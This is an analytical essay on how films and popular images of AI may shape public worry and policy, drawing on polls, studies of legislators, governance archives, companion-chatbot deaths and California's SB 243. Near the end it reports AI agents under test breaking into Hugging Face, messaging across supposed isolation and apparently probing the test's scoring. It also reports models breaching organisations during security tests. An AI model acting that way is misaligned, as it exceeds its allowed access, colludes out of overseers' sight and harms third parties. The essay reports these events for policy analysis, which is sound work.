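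Expectations of growth may matter as much as present wealth. Ipsos' *Conflicting Global Perceptions around AI present Mixed Signals for Brands*, which describes a survey of 30 countries, reports that excitement about AI "seems tied to economic outlooks". People who expect their country to get richer may welcome a new technology that others see as a threat to what they have.

Differences in trust in government, and not only in AI stories, could explain why people in different countries name different risks. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* finds that people in Southeast Asian countries are consistently the most optimistic about AI and the most trusting of their own governments to regulate it. Someone who trusts the government to regulate AI has less reason to bring up governance when an interviewer asks what could go wrong.

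Experience of AI also varies between countries. Nigeria, Egypt, the United Arab Emirates, India, China and Saudi Arabia had the highest use of AI and the highest trust in it in the 47-country survey, while Japan had some of the lowest levels of AI training. Using AI may lead people to trust it, or the reverse. Newspapers in different countries emphasise different harms, and governments hope for different things from AI. Even a real difference in which risks people notice therefore need not come from films or comics.

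Translation adds a further difficulty, because a word for mild unease in one language may become a word for dread in another. So does response style, meaning the way people use a rating scale regardless of what they feel. Survey researchers have often found that Japanese respondents choose the middle of a scale more than Americans do. Some invented numbers show how much this can matter. Suppose that 100 Americans and 100 Japanese people feel exactly the same about AI, but half of the Japanese who would otherwise have chosen "slightly" or "very" choose "moderately" instead:

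| How worried? | Americans | Japanese |
|---|---|---|
| Not at all | 20 | 20 |
| Slightly | 20 | 10 |
| Moderately | 20 | 40 |
| Very | 20 | 10 |
| Extremely | 20 | 20 |

The cutoff a poll uses for "worried" can change which country appears more worried, even when people in both feel the same. Counting every answer from "moderately" upwards gives 60% for the United States and 70% for Japan, while counting only "very" and "extremely" gives 40% and 30%. The University of Melbourne and KPMG count "moderately" as worried, so their 70% for Japan may partly reflect a preference among Japanese respondents for the middle of the scale.

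### How much stories could explain

When pollsters ask about specific risks, people in nearly every country rank the same harms highest and lowest, which leaves little variation for popular images of AI to explain. Trust in AI varies much more, from 25% in Finland to 79% in Nigeria. But people can trust AI and still notice its risks, and differences in trust match differences in wealth more closely than any known divide between countries whose stories show robots as friendly and those whose stories show them as hostile.

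The unprompted answers are consistent with a larger effect from stories. East Asians mentioned surveillance six percentage points less often than interviewees as a whole. If stories explained that entire gap, they would have kept about one East Asian in 16 from mentioning it. The other differences in the table are between one and three points. The true effect of stories could be larger if something else pushed the answers in the opposite direction, or it could be zero.

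None of these studies measured the imaginary separately from the attitude it is supposed to explain. Researchers usually infer the influence of stories from nationality, for example by assuming that Japanese people have been influenced by Astro Boy. The argument becomes circular if they then treat friendly answers as proof of a friendly imaginary. Folk and colleagues came closest to avoiding this, since they measured anthropomorphism as well as attitudes. But people could also come to see human qualities in machines through religion, upbringing or long use of chatbots, not only through stories.

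Researchers could avoid circular reasoning by asking people in several countries which AI stories they know best, as Young and Carpenter did with American viewers, and separately asking them what could go wrong with AI. They could then compare people within each country. If Japanese people who know *The Terminator* best mentioned loss of control more often than those who know Doraemon best, Japan's economy, government and language could not explain the difference.

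## What moves policymakers and which risks their documents address

A film could affect a country's laws without changing public opinion if it impressed a president or the chair of a committee. Signs of this influence could appear in what gets policymakers' attention or in the documents they write.

### Emails to legislators

Schiff and Schiff (2023), in *Narratives and Expert Information in Agenda-setting*, tested what gets legislators' attention by emailing more than 7,300 US state legislative offices in late 2021. Working with an AI think tank, they randomly sent each office one of six versions of the email. Some offices received a story about AI, others received expert information with a fact sheet, and a control group received only background on the think tank and a link to its website. Some emails stressed technological competition and others stressed ethics. The competition story was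 about the rivalry between the United States and China, and the ethics story was about Robert Williams, whom police wrongly arrested because of facial recognition.

Expert information increased engagement by 28% and stories by 34% compared with the control emails, and Schiff and Schiff treat the two as equally effective. The ethical frame also did as well as the economic one, and they add in a summary of the study that this was true regardless of party.

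"Engagement" meant clicking a link in the email, or registering for or attending a webinar that December. These actions are signs of curiosity and take much less commitment than voting for a bill. Since the emails went to offices, an assistant may often have clicked the link. The percentages are also relative. If 10 in every 100 offices had responded to the control email, a 34% increase would bring that to 13 or 14.

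Legislators' similar response to the two frames is better evidence on the filtering claim than their similar response to stories and facts. If the progress imaginary had led them to see AI only as a contest with China, they should have clicked less on emails about ethics. But the emails presented legislators with a risk, as a pollster's list does, so the experiment can't show which risks they would have thought of themselves. It also took place a year before ChatGPT's release and did not include a frame about losing control of AI.

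Offices in states with little experience of AI policy engaged more than other offices with both stories and expert information. They were as interested in the expert information as in the stories, even though newcomers to a subject might be the most easily influenced by a familiar image.

Emails from think tanks also compete with many other influences on policymakers. CSMaP's *How Do State Lawmakers Decide What to Prioritize?* (2025), from a research centre at New York University, reports that state legislators take their priorities from national politicians and, even more, from politically engaged partisans in their own states.

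### Whether Congress follows the public

If popular images affect policy through voters, politicians' attention should follow the public's. Schiff (2024), in *Framing contestation and public influence on policymakers*, looked for this pattern in Twitter messages from 2017 to 2019. He collected 4.9 million public messages with the hashtag #AI, 1,477 messages about AI from members of Congress and 5,773 articles from *The New York Times*. He used keyword lists to sort them into three frames: innovation, ethics (including bias, inequality and transparency) and international competition.

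The table shows how much more Congress tweeted in weeks when public tweeting was higher by one standard deviation.

| Subject | Usual tweets from Congress per week | Increase | P |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI in general | 6.66 | 22.4% | 0.003 |
| Innovation | 2.28 | 20.2% | 0.015 |
| Ethics | 1.98 | 13.1% | 0.149 |
| International competition | 0.81 | 3.7% | 0.733 |

Congress had much less influence on the public, at about 2% for AI in general. A second model, of effects that took a week or two to appear, gave similar results, with the public accounting for about a tenth of the variation in Congress's attention to AI. The public's influence is a little surprising for such a technical subject, since Schiff cites a study of 100 policy topics in which the general public did not lead Congress.

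Schiff concludes that the public leads policymakers' attention to AI in general but has no special role in drawing attention to its ethical side. The evidence for the second point is weaker than it looks. The estimate for ethics is 0.26 extra tweets a week, with a standard error of about 0.18 (worked out from P, as for Hoes and Gilardi's results). The approximate 95% interval is:

0.26 ± 1.96 × 0.18 = −0.09 to +0.61 tweets

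Compared with the usual 1.98 tweets, that is anything from a 5% fall to a 31% rise. The 20% rise for innovation is well within this range, so the public may have had as much influence on ethics as on innovation.

A simpler comparison supports Schiff better. Over the three years, the share of Congress's AI tweets that mentioned ethics rose from almost nothing to about half, while the public's share rose only from 5% or 6% to 8%. Members of Congress evidently became interested in ethics without prompting from these Twitter users. They may have learned about it from researchers, campaigners or the news. More AI coverage in *The New York Times* was also associated with more tweets from Congress, though for ethics the link was again too uncertain to rely on.

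People who tweet with #AI are not typical voters, and many probably work with the technology. Schiff also warns that the results don't prove causation, because an event such as a scandal could prompt the public and Congress to tweet in the same week. Even so, Congress's interest in ethics grew, and it took up the immediate harms that *The Terminator* supposedly hides faster than any others. This fits poorly with the idea that films frighten voters, who then direct their representatives.

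### The campaign against killer robots

In at least one case, the Terminator seems to have discouraged campaigners from taking up the issue of autonomous weapons. For *Rethinking the Political / -Science- / Fiction Nexus*, Carpenter (2016) interviewed leading campaigners against these weapons and observed their events. In an earlier article for Good Authority, *The SkyNet factor* (2014), she reported that journalists were already comparing such weapons to the Terminator in 2007. When a group of worried scientists and philosophers asked disarmament organisations for help, the organisations refused because of the hype, fearing that people would treat the subject as science fiction or accuse them of stirring up Hollywood-style fears. The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots started in 2013, about six years after scientists first raised the alarm.

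Once it had started, the campaign used the film's notoriety carefully. It used the term "killer robots" in press releases because ordinary people understood it, but in reports to governments it wrote "fully autonomous weapons" and discussed the laws of war. Its mascot was a friendly robot named David Wreckham. Marc Garlasco, a veteran of disarmament campaigns, thought it best to mention science fiction early and then move on to real weapons.

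In May 2014 experts and governments met at the United Nations in Geneva to discuss autonomous weapons. By Carpenter's account, no campaigner mentioned *The Terminator* or *RoboCop*. Those who brought up science fiction wanted to dismiss the campaign's arguments as hype. One expert began his slides with a picture from *Terminator 2* and promised to be "objective" instead of demonising the weapons.

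This is better evidence than most that a warning can suffer because it sounds like a film, since the organisations waited for fear of that. But it comes from what campaigners told Carpenter, and they may have had other reasons to wait. Fully autonomous weapons did not exist yet, and a small organisation has to choose its causes. The image did not keep the subject away from governments for long, since the Geneva meeting took place 13 months after the campaign began.

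### Film nights at Camp David

Two stories about American presidents suggest a more direct route from films to policy. In the first, Ronald Reagan watched *WarGames* at Camp David in June 1983. In the film, a teenager breaks into a military computer and almost starts a nuclear war. According to *Dark Territory* (2016), the journalist Fred Kaplan's history of cyberwar, Reagan asked General John Vessey, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, whether such a thing could happen. Vessey looked into it and told Reagan a week later that the problem was much worse than Reagan thought. In September 1984 Reagan signed a directive on the security of government computers and telecommunications.

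Given the sequence of events, the film probably prompted Reagan's question, but its role in the directive, which came 15 months later, is less clear. In the summer of 1983, a group of young hackers from Milwaukee also made the news by breaking into real computers, including one at the Los Alamos nuclear laboratory. The substance of the warning predated the film. Kaplan reports that the film's writers consulted Willis Ware, an engineer who had described the weaknesses of networked computers in 1967. In Kingdon's terms, the film may have helped turn a condition into a problem, but specialists supplied the proposals.

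The directive that followed *WarGames* was about protecting computers from intruders, the less far-fetched half of the plot. Critics of the menace imaginary might have expected the film to draw attention to the other half, in which a computer nearly launches missiles by itself because it cannot tell a game from a war.

The second story is weaker. In October 2023, as President Biden issued his executive order on AI, his deputy chief of staff Bruce Reed told the Associated Press that Biden had watched *Mission: Impossible – Dead Reckoning Part One* at Camp David. The film's villain is an AI that has escaped human control. Reed said the film would have given Biden plenty to worry about if he had not been worried already, which falls short of claiming that it changed his mind. He also said Biden had seen fake images of himself and learned about software that imitates voices.

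Biden's government was working on AI before the film opened in July 2023. It had published a blueprint for an "AI Bill of Rights" in October 2022 and met the heads of leading AI companies in May 2023. The order also covered immediate harms that have nothing to do with the film. The film could still have affected how strongly Biden felt about the most powerful models, but Reed's remark does not show that it changed any part of the order.

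Anecdotes like these can show that fiction sometimes reaches people in power, but not how often it changes what they do. The Reagans watched hundreds of films at Camp David, and journalists don't hear about the ones that led to nothing. Better evidence would be dated drafts of an order that show a new provision after the screening, along with a memo that gives the film as the reason.

### The risks in governance documents

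Laws and official reports leave a fuller record than film nights do. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a think tank at Georgetown University, keeps AGORA, an archive of AI laws, bills, orders and guidance. In *Mapping the AI Governance Landscape*, Mylius, Slattery and colleagues (2025) began sorting AGORA's documents by the same MIT catalogue of 24 risks that the news study and the expert panel used. By April 2026 the project covered more than 1,000 documents, according to CSET's *Mapping the AI Governance Landscape* (2026).

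According to the MIT AI Risk Initiative, the most widely covered risks were security weaknesses in AI systems, governance failure, unreliable systems, loss of privacy and lack of transparency. The least covered were the welfare of AI systems, multi-agent risks (such as AI systems colluding with one another), the devaluation of human work, power centralisation and environmental harm. Most of the documents are American, and most of those are federal, so the ranking does not represent the whole world.

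A language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, did the sorting. CSET says the team chose it after comparing five models with six human reviewers on only six documents. The model tended to find coverage of a risk wherever a document used governance language. MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Governance Map* warns that the model misapplied the category "governance failure", so that category may be ranked too high. The low rankings are easier to trust, since a model that finds too much coverage is unlikely to have missed much of it.

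Hung, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026), in *Mapping U.S. Federal AI Governance Against Sector Vulnerability*, used these classifications to study 684 proposed and enacted federal documents whose last major activity was between January 2020 and 20 January 2026. They measured breadth, the share of all documents that mention a risk, and depth, the share of those mentions with "good coverage". Good coverage requires a clear description of measures against the risk, typically at least a paragraph long.

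| Risk | Documents that mention it | Breadth | Good coverage | Depth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| System security | 332 | 48.5% | 73 | 22.0% |
| Competitive dynamics (the AI race) | 251 | 36.7% | 41 | 16.3% |
| Loss of privacy | 184 | 26.9% | 48 | 26.1% |
| Dangerous capabilities | 123 | 18.0% | 40 | 32.5% |
| Unfair discrimination | 87 | 12.7% | 37 | 42.5% |
| Over-reliance | 82 | 12.0% | 24 | 29.3% |
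| Loss of human agency | 64 | 9.4% | 16 | 25.0% |
| AI pursuing its own goals | 38 | 5.6% | 10 | 26.3% |
| Environmental harm | 38 | 5.6% | 2 | 5.3% |
| Inequality and worse jobs | 36 | 5.3% | 7 | 19.4% |
| Power centralisation | 21 | 3.1% | 1 | 4.8% |
| Multi-agent risks | 9 | 1.3% | 1 | 11.1% |

Judging by these figures, policymakers do not seem preoccupied with The Terminator. AI pursuing its own goals, the category closest to the film, appears in 38 documents, fewer than half as many as discrimination. Dangerous capabilities appear in more documents than discrimination, but that category includes people using AI to build weapons or break into computers.

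However, like the news study, Hung and colleagues' study gives one total for the whole period, which would hide any shift after the extinction warnings of 2023. Yearly counts would be more useful, provided they allowed for the time laws take to pass. Several of the laws took more than a year, and one took 664 days, so a law can reflect what worried its drafters two years earlier.

The low figure for jobs suggests that public concern does not simply turn into policy. Job loss is among Americans' top worries about AI when pollsters mention it, and socioeconomic harm ranked first in American news coverage of AI. Yet only one federal document in 19 mentions inequality or worse jobs as a risk of AI.

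Officials had clearly heard of over-reliance, which appears in the documents almost as often as discrimination, though critics of the companion image can point out that only 24 documents deal with it in any detail, and only 16 with loss of agency. The over-reliance category also includes cases such as a doctor or soldier trusting a system too much, which have little to do with picturing AI as a friend.

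The figures on power centralisation are the best evidence for critics of the progress imaginary. The expert panel placed it among the five most severe risks, but only 21 documents mention it and only one does so in detail. Competitive dynamics appear in 251, about twelve times as many. The catalogue defines competitive dynamics as the danger that a race leads developers to release unsafe systems. A document that only urged America to stay ahead should not count, but the language model may have counted some, which would fit the category's low depth score.

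*Most AI Governance Doesn't Govern* (Franklin, 2026) found a similar gap when it scored 21 governance instruments on 29 kinds of risk, from 0 for no mention to 3 for provisions with enforcement. The average score was 0.64, and economic and social risks were almost absent. One person did the scoring, but it used a different list of risks.

### Other explanations for the gaps

Popular images are only one possible reason officials write about some risks and not others. Hung and colleagues suggest that risks get more attention when they fit established legal categories. This could explain the attention to privacy and computer security, which have had laws and standards for decades. It could also explain why multi-agent risks get less attention, since nobody has settled who is responsible when two companies' systems cause damage together.

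Discrimination fits this pattern less well. Civil rights law already provides a category for it, yet fewer than half as many documents mention unfair discrimination as mention privacy. Of the documents that do mention it, 42.5% describe specific measures, one of the highest figures for any risk. Legal tools may therefore help officials write about a risk in detail without making them more likely to raise it.

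Lobbying could also explain some of the gaps, but the evidence is thin. In *How New Issues Become Polarized*, Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff (2026) surveyed 129 state legislators and studied how Idaho, Colorado and Illinois passed AI regulations between 2019 and 2022. They found that lobbying became more coordinated as the subject matured. They also describe "subsystem shopping", in which people who want a law attach it to whichever area of policy gives it the best chance of passing. For example, supporters of limits on facial recognition could present them as a matter of policing, privacy or government purchasing. Each choice might lead to a law that emphasises a different risk, even if the same incident inspired it.

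Jacobson and colleagues don't show that lobbyists removed particular risks from bills, and only about 2% of the legislators they approached answered the survey. Lobbying also probably doesn't explain why the federal documents almost never address power concentration, because Hung and colleagues counted bills as well as laws. Even a company that can stop a bill from passing can't easily keep all 535 members of Congress from introducing one.

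The responsibilities of government agencies explain more about which risks the documents address than popular images of AI do. Of the 684 documents, 415 mention national security and 392 mention other public administration, while only 93 mention finance. An official who writes rules for buying military software has to ask whether an enemy could break into it and whether it will work in bad conditions, but she has no reason to discuss lonely people who depend on chatbots. If over-reliance ranked much higher in documents that apply mainly to private companies, that would suggest she left it out because of her job rather than her picture of AI.

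Finance also shows how misleading the archive can be. Hung and colleagues compared experts' ratings of how vulnerable each sector is, rescaled to run from 0 to 1, with the share of documents on a risk that mention the sector. Only 20% of the documents on fraud mention finance. If every expert had given finance the highest rating for fraud, the gap would be:

1 − 0.20 = 0.80

Finance has the widest gap of any sector on this measure. But Hung and colleagues acknowledge that the two numbers measure different things. Banks also already have to obey many laws against fraud, and AGORA generally leaves out laws that apply to AI but don't mention it.

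The same omission makes environmental harm and power concentration look more neglected than they are. A data centre must obey pollution laws even if those laws don't mention AI, and antitrust law already limits what a dominant company may do. Hung and colleagues therefore caution that limited coverage in these documents does not prove that a risk is unregulated.

But antitrust law is aimed at companies, so it would not stop a president from using AI to stage a coup. Other laws and the Constitution might, but their drafters assumed that governments need people to carry out orders. Members of Congress could address this danger in an AI bill, and they are not limited by an agency's remit or by existing legal categories. The progress imaginary may partly explain why so few have tried, though members may also be reluctant to limit a president of their own party.

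## Whether events and direct experience override stories

Sceptics argue that voters and politicians worry about what happens to them and what they see in the news, and that stories only give them words for those worries. Nobody has yet used AI to stage a coup, and that alone could explain why Congress seldom writes about the risk.

The Los Angeles Times article *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026) quotes Ron Theusch, a truck driver in rural Minnesota who fits this account well. His greatest worry about AI is that people like him will lose their jobs, and he can picture self-driving trucks running on the interstate day and night. He also brings up *The Terminator*, "where the robots came back and killed everybody", and says people relate to it. But if the film decided which risks he noticed, he probably wouldn't put jobs first.

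Other evidence also suggests that experience matters more than stories. After ChatGPT came out, the students whom Vicsek and Pinter interviewed relied less on films and more on what they had tried themselves. Americans who saw high risks most often gave Pew a reason that newspapers seldom covered but any teacher could observe. On this view, people use "Terminator" the way they use "Orwellian", which they apply to surveillance they already dislike, whether or not they have read the novel.

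Two recent cases test the sceptics' account. Officials have responded to dependence on AI, which critics say its friendly image hides, and to loss of control, which critics say the Terminator makes look silly. Each response followed a particular event. Defenders of the filtering claim can accept this and still ask which words and pictures people used, which remedies followed, and why similar events drew no response.

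### Focusing events

Kingdon called an event that pushes a problem onto the government's agenda a focusing event, but he defined the term loosely. *During Disaster* (DeLeo, Taylor and colleagues, 2021) points out that his definition covers disasters, a policymaker's personal experience and "a powerful symbol that catches on". Reagan's viewing of the film *WarGames* might therefore qualify. A theory that counts films as events can't be used to test whether events matter more than films.

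In *After Disaster*, a study of earthquakes, hurricanes, oil spills and nuclear accidents, the political scientist Thomas Birkland used a narrower definition. His "potential focusing event" is sudden and fairly rare, and it harms a particular place or group or reveals that such harm could follow. The public and policymakers learn about it at almost the same time. Birkland included "potential" because nobody can tell beforehand whether an event will change anything.

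An event of this kind shows that existing policy has failed, which gives groups that already wanted change a better argument. According to *Focusing Events, Mobilization, and Agenda Setting* (Birkland, 1998), these groups often try to widen the issue, while others try to contain it. How people frame the event narrows the range of remedies. Public interest soon fades, so anyone who wants a new law has to act quickly.

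The grounding of the *Exxon Valdez*, which spilled oil off Alaska in 1989, ended a long deadlock in Congress and led to the Oil Pollution Act of 1990. School shootings also attract enormous attention but seldom lead to new laws. DeLeo and colleagues attribute this to rival campaigners, who fill the debate with their own accounts of the problem. They also cite research suggesting that a single event is rarely enough and experience usually has to accumulate. Even a new law doesn't prove that anybody has learned from an event, since many such laws only give existing programmes more money.

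Sceptics can therefore use Birkland's theory to argue that events determine when a government pays attention, and defenders of the filtering claim can use it to argue that framing influences what the government does next.

### Deaths linked to companion chatbots

In February 2024 Sewell Setzer, a 14-year-old in Florida, killed himself after months of conversations with a character on Character.AI. Most people first heard of him in October, when his mother, Megan Garcia, sued the company. The lawsuit was closer to a focusing event, by Birkland's definition, than the death was, because the public and policymakers learned of the case from the lawsuit at the same time. Families in Texas sued in December, and a California state senator, Steve Padilla, introduced a bill on companion chatbots, SB 243, the following month.

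The number of cases kept growing. In August 2025 the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, sued OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT had encouraged their son's suicide. The Google searches for "AI regulation" that Trippenbach and colleagues tracked finally rose from almost nothing at that point. In September the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces American consumer protection law, ordered seven companies to explain how they limit the harm their companion chatbots do to children. Raine's father and Garcia testified to a Senate subcommittee a few days later. Governor Newsom signed SB 243 on 13 October, less than a year after Garcia's lawsuit.

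The law requires companies to tell users that a companion chatbot is artificial if a reasonable person might think otherwise, and to have a procedure for responding to users who talk about suicide. If a company knows that a user is a minor, it must remind the child at least every three hours to take a break and that the chatbot is not human. Users injured by a violation can sue.

China followed with rules on human-like AI services, in force since 15 July 2026. Shortly before they took effect, the South China Morning Post reported that two of the country's largest technology companies were withdrawing a product because of the rules ("ByteDance and Alibaba to disable humanlike AI custom agents as new rules loom", July 2026).

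This is a serious problem for the view that the companion image makes dependence invisible, because companies were still advertising friendly assistants when legislators acted. The lawsuits' effect on public opinion is less clear. Two months before the Raine lawsuit, Americans told Pew they were worried about eroding abilities and connections, so coverage of that case cannot have caused the worry, though coverage of Garcia's might have contributed.

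Defenders of the filtering claim can reasonably argue that a familiar story was available to shape the language of the American debate, even though it wasn't a story about AI. Much of that debate was about children and suicide, and politicians had already spent years arguing over what social media did to children. Jacobson and colleagues note that how a problem is defined affects who gets a say in solving it. Once the problem was defined as child safety, senators invited bereaved parents. If it had been defined as adult loneliness, they might have invited doctors or held no hearing.

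The companion image also partly shaped the remedies. Reminding users that a chatbot is not human makes sense if they are harmed because they forget it. But Weizenbaum's secretary knew that ELIZA was a program, and one of Chiu and Foote's interviewees confided in Replika *because* it was a bot, so for people like them the reminder addresses the wrong problem. SB 243 also applies only to chatbots that can meet a user's social needs, so it would probably not cover a plain homework program that did all of a pupil's thinking for her.

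But the image did not lead to a single remedy. On the day he signed SB 243, Newsom vetoed a stricter bill, AB 1064, because he feared it could amount to a ban on companion chatbots for children. The draft rules that China's internet regulator published in December 2025 went further than SB 243 in a different way. They would require companies to assess how dependent their users were and to intervene if users showed signs of addiction. China had already limited how long children could play online games, so this difference may have more to do with regulatory habits than with popular images of AI.

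Two comparable events were widely reported but did not lead to a law like California's on AI companions. On Christmas Day 2021, a young man broke into the grounds of Windsor Castle with a crossbow, intending to kill the Queen, after his Replika companion had encouraged him. In 2023, a Belgian newspaper reported that a man had killed himself after weeks of conversations with a chatbot called Eliza. By contrast, Italy's data protection authority acted against Replika in February 2023, before the Belgian death became known, citing risks to children and emotionally vulnerable people.

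Sceptics can explain most of this pattern without mentioning stories. The later victims were children, their parents went to court, and by 2025 far more families had a chatbot at home. The cases had also accumulated, as Birkland's theory would predict. A child's innocence may make a better story than a grown man's obsession, but it also affects what legislators can justify, because adults have a right to make choices that a 14-year-old does not.

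### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking skills broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July. In August, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, published "Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...". It reported that about 1,200 agents that should have been isolated from one another had exchanged messages, and that about 700 had joined the attack.

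The break-in fits Birkland's definition better than the deaths of Setzer and Raine do. It was sudden and unusual, it came to light within days, and it suggested that more capable agents could do worse. Senator Josh Hawley began an investigation early in September, as Axios reported that month in "OpenAI faces Senate probe into Hugging Face breach".

Events other than the break-in may also have caused alarm. The Blaze's *Poll* (2026) describes warnings from current and former Anthropic employees that AI could kill everyone, an essay by Dario Amodei in favour of slowing down, and a bill from Senator Bernie Sanders to ban artificial superintelligence. These came in September, shortly before or during the polls that people now cite as evidence of alarm. Under Kuran and Sunstein's theory of cascades, much of the alarm would come from the public statements, while under a theory of focusing events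 it would come from the break-in. The warnings may have been a response to the break-in, which makes the effects of the two even harder to separate.

On 29 September, President Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed a voluntary accord on internal controls and outside auditors. The Associated Press (September 2026) reported it under the headline "Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development". The signing came only 75 days after Hugging Face disclosed the attack, so it is too early to say that the United States will not pass a law.

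### Polls after the break-in

How much the public appears to fear extinction depends heavily on the question asked. A poll by ABC News, *The Washington Post* and Ipsos, reported in The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers*, produced a low figure. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) produced a much higher one. The survey for Politico that The Blaze describes could be read as showing either low or high fear.

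| Source | Answers counted | Share of Americans |
|---|---|---|
| The Pulse of NH | "High risk" of human extinction | 33% |
| The Blaze | AI will almost certainly destroy humanity, or there is a significant risk that it will | 37% |
| The Blaze | The same, plus those who see a moderate risk | 63% |
| Quinnipiac University Poll | Very or somewhat concerned that future AI could threaten human survival | 73% |

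All these polls date from September and October 2026, so public opinion can't have changed enough to explain a range of 40 percentage points. Comparing the 73% with an older poll that used stricter wording would suggest a dramatic effect of the break-in that might not exist.

Quinnipiac asked one question in both March and September: whether AI would do more harm than good in people's daily lives. In September, 53% of Americans thought it would, little changed from March. The break-in and the warnings together had hardly affected people's overall opinion of AI. But the question was about daily life, and someone who took the attack very seriously might still expect AI to help with everyday tasks such as filing a tax return.

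YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* reports that this concern rose from 42% to 61% among liberals between 2023 and 2026, but barely changed among conservatives, going from 45% to 44%. The agents' break-in at the company was the same event for both groups, so events alone cannot explain why only liberals became more worried. Two surveys three years apart also can't show when liberals changed their minds, which may have been well before July, perhaps because a president they distrust opposed regulation.

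Jacobson and colleagues suggest that treating AI as a new problem may avoid activating party divisions, while tying it to an old one can activate them. Loss of control is a very new political problem, yet it seems to have become partisan. In the ABC News poll, 40% of Democrats and 24% of Republicans saw a high risk of extinction. YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) reports a similar gap for AI risks in general, which 53% of Democrats and 29% of Republicans called very serious.

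Yet CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reports a poll from the same week in which views did not closely follow party or age. People who expected AI to take jobs were also more pessimistic about other aspects of it. This supports the sceptics if those people were judging by their own workplaces. It also resembles the general worry about AI that Clearer Thinking found, which makes people rate every danger higher.

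Despite the break-in and the Terminator, people seem to worry more about humans misusing AI than about AI acting on its own. In a Quinnipiac poll, 52% were more concerned about humans using AI to do harm, while 33% were more concerned about AI agents acting on their own. The CBS News poll also found more worry about human misuse. This is surprising so soon after agents carried out a large attack by themselves. People may have been thinking of scams and fake videos, which they encounter far more often.

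Hacking by AI ranked first among the five dangers for which The Pulse of NH gives figures, with 73% of Americans seeing a high risk. Job loss followed at 65%, and the loss of people's ability to make their own decisions without AI at 62%. Cybersecurity was already among the greatest worries about AI in almost every country that the University of Melbourne and KPMG surveyed, long before any agents attacked Hugging Face, so that break-in may not explain why hacking ranked first.

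### A rogue or an accident

The coverage used the kind of imagery that critics of the menace imaginary object to. Fortune's headline in August 2026 called the break-in a "rogue AI attack", Quinnipiac referred to "rogue AI agents" when it introduced its poll, and the Los Angeles Times described AI that evades human control as "once the stuff of science fiction". METR's less dramatic explanation was that the attack was mainly an attempt to find out how the test's scoring worked. That sounds more like the story of King Midas, whose wish was granted too literally, than like Skynet.

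An editor could have described the same facts as negligence by a company whose test had damaged another business. Readers might then have called for compensation or a law making developers liable. Calling the agents "rogue" blames them instead, and so suggests that they need tighter control. This is a reasonable guess, but no one has tested it on coverage of the break-in. An experiment could give people METR's findings under each headline and ask them who was responsible and what should happen next.

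But *The Terminator* had little influence on the remedy that followed, which was outside audits and board committees. Governments usually demand these of banks, and companies find them easier to accept than a ban. The public would have gone further. In Quinnipiac's poll, 86% supported making AI companies meet independent safety standards, even if that slowed development, and 30% wanted companies to stop developing powerful AI until somebody could evaluate its safety.

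The progress imaginary may explain part of the gap between what the public wanted and what it got. The Los Angeles Times reports that Trump resisted a slowdown because he feared China would gain an advantage. Many voters also still believed this story after the break-in. In the CBS News poll, most Americans wanted to slow AI down, but most also thought the United States had to develop it faster than China. irtafax's *Розвиток ШІ хочуть пригальмувати* (2026), a Ukrainian summary of the Politico survey, reports that almost half of Trump's voters thought America should stay ahead even at some risk. The same survey found that between 45% and 51% of people favoured a pause in each of six countries, five of which are not serious contenders in the race. Company lobbying could explain the weak accord equally well.

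Public reaction to similar incidents has depended on disclosure. Anadolu Agency (July 2026) reported in "Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests" that Anthropic revealed at the end of July that its models had broken into real organisations in tests dating back to April. The public didn't react for months because it didn't know. A company that kept such incidents secret could prevent a focusing event more reliably than any film could.

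In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike, which did not involve AI, disabled about 8.5 million computers, grounded flights and disrupted hospitals. It caused far more immediate disruption than the break-in at Hugging Face, yet it did not lead to mass worry about human survival. Unlike a faulty update, AI agents can plan their next attack, and future ones will probably do it better. That is a better reason to treat the two events differently than the lack of films in which a software update destroys the world, which a defender of the filtering claim would point to.

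### Harms without a date

Even if sceptics are right that events matter more than stories, the public may overlook serious risks, because some harms never produce an event. DeLeo and colleagues argue that the COVID-19 pandemic lacked the features of a classic focusing event, since it developed over months and experts had expected something like it. Such problems usually reach the agenda through indicators, such as the number of people infected. Officials can act on an indicator only if somebody collects it, and nobody counts, for example, the people who no longer make decisions without asking a chatbot.

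Events, like stories, may draw more attention to some risks than to others, favouring harms that have a victim and a date. SB 243 deals much more with suicide than with adults who gradually stop seeing their friends. The slow scenario that Kulveit and colleagues describe may never include a distinct event for newspapers to report.
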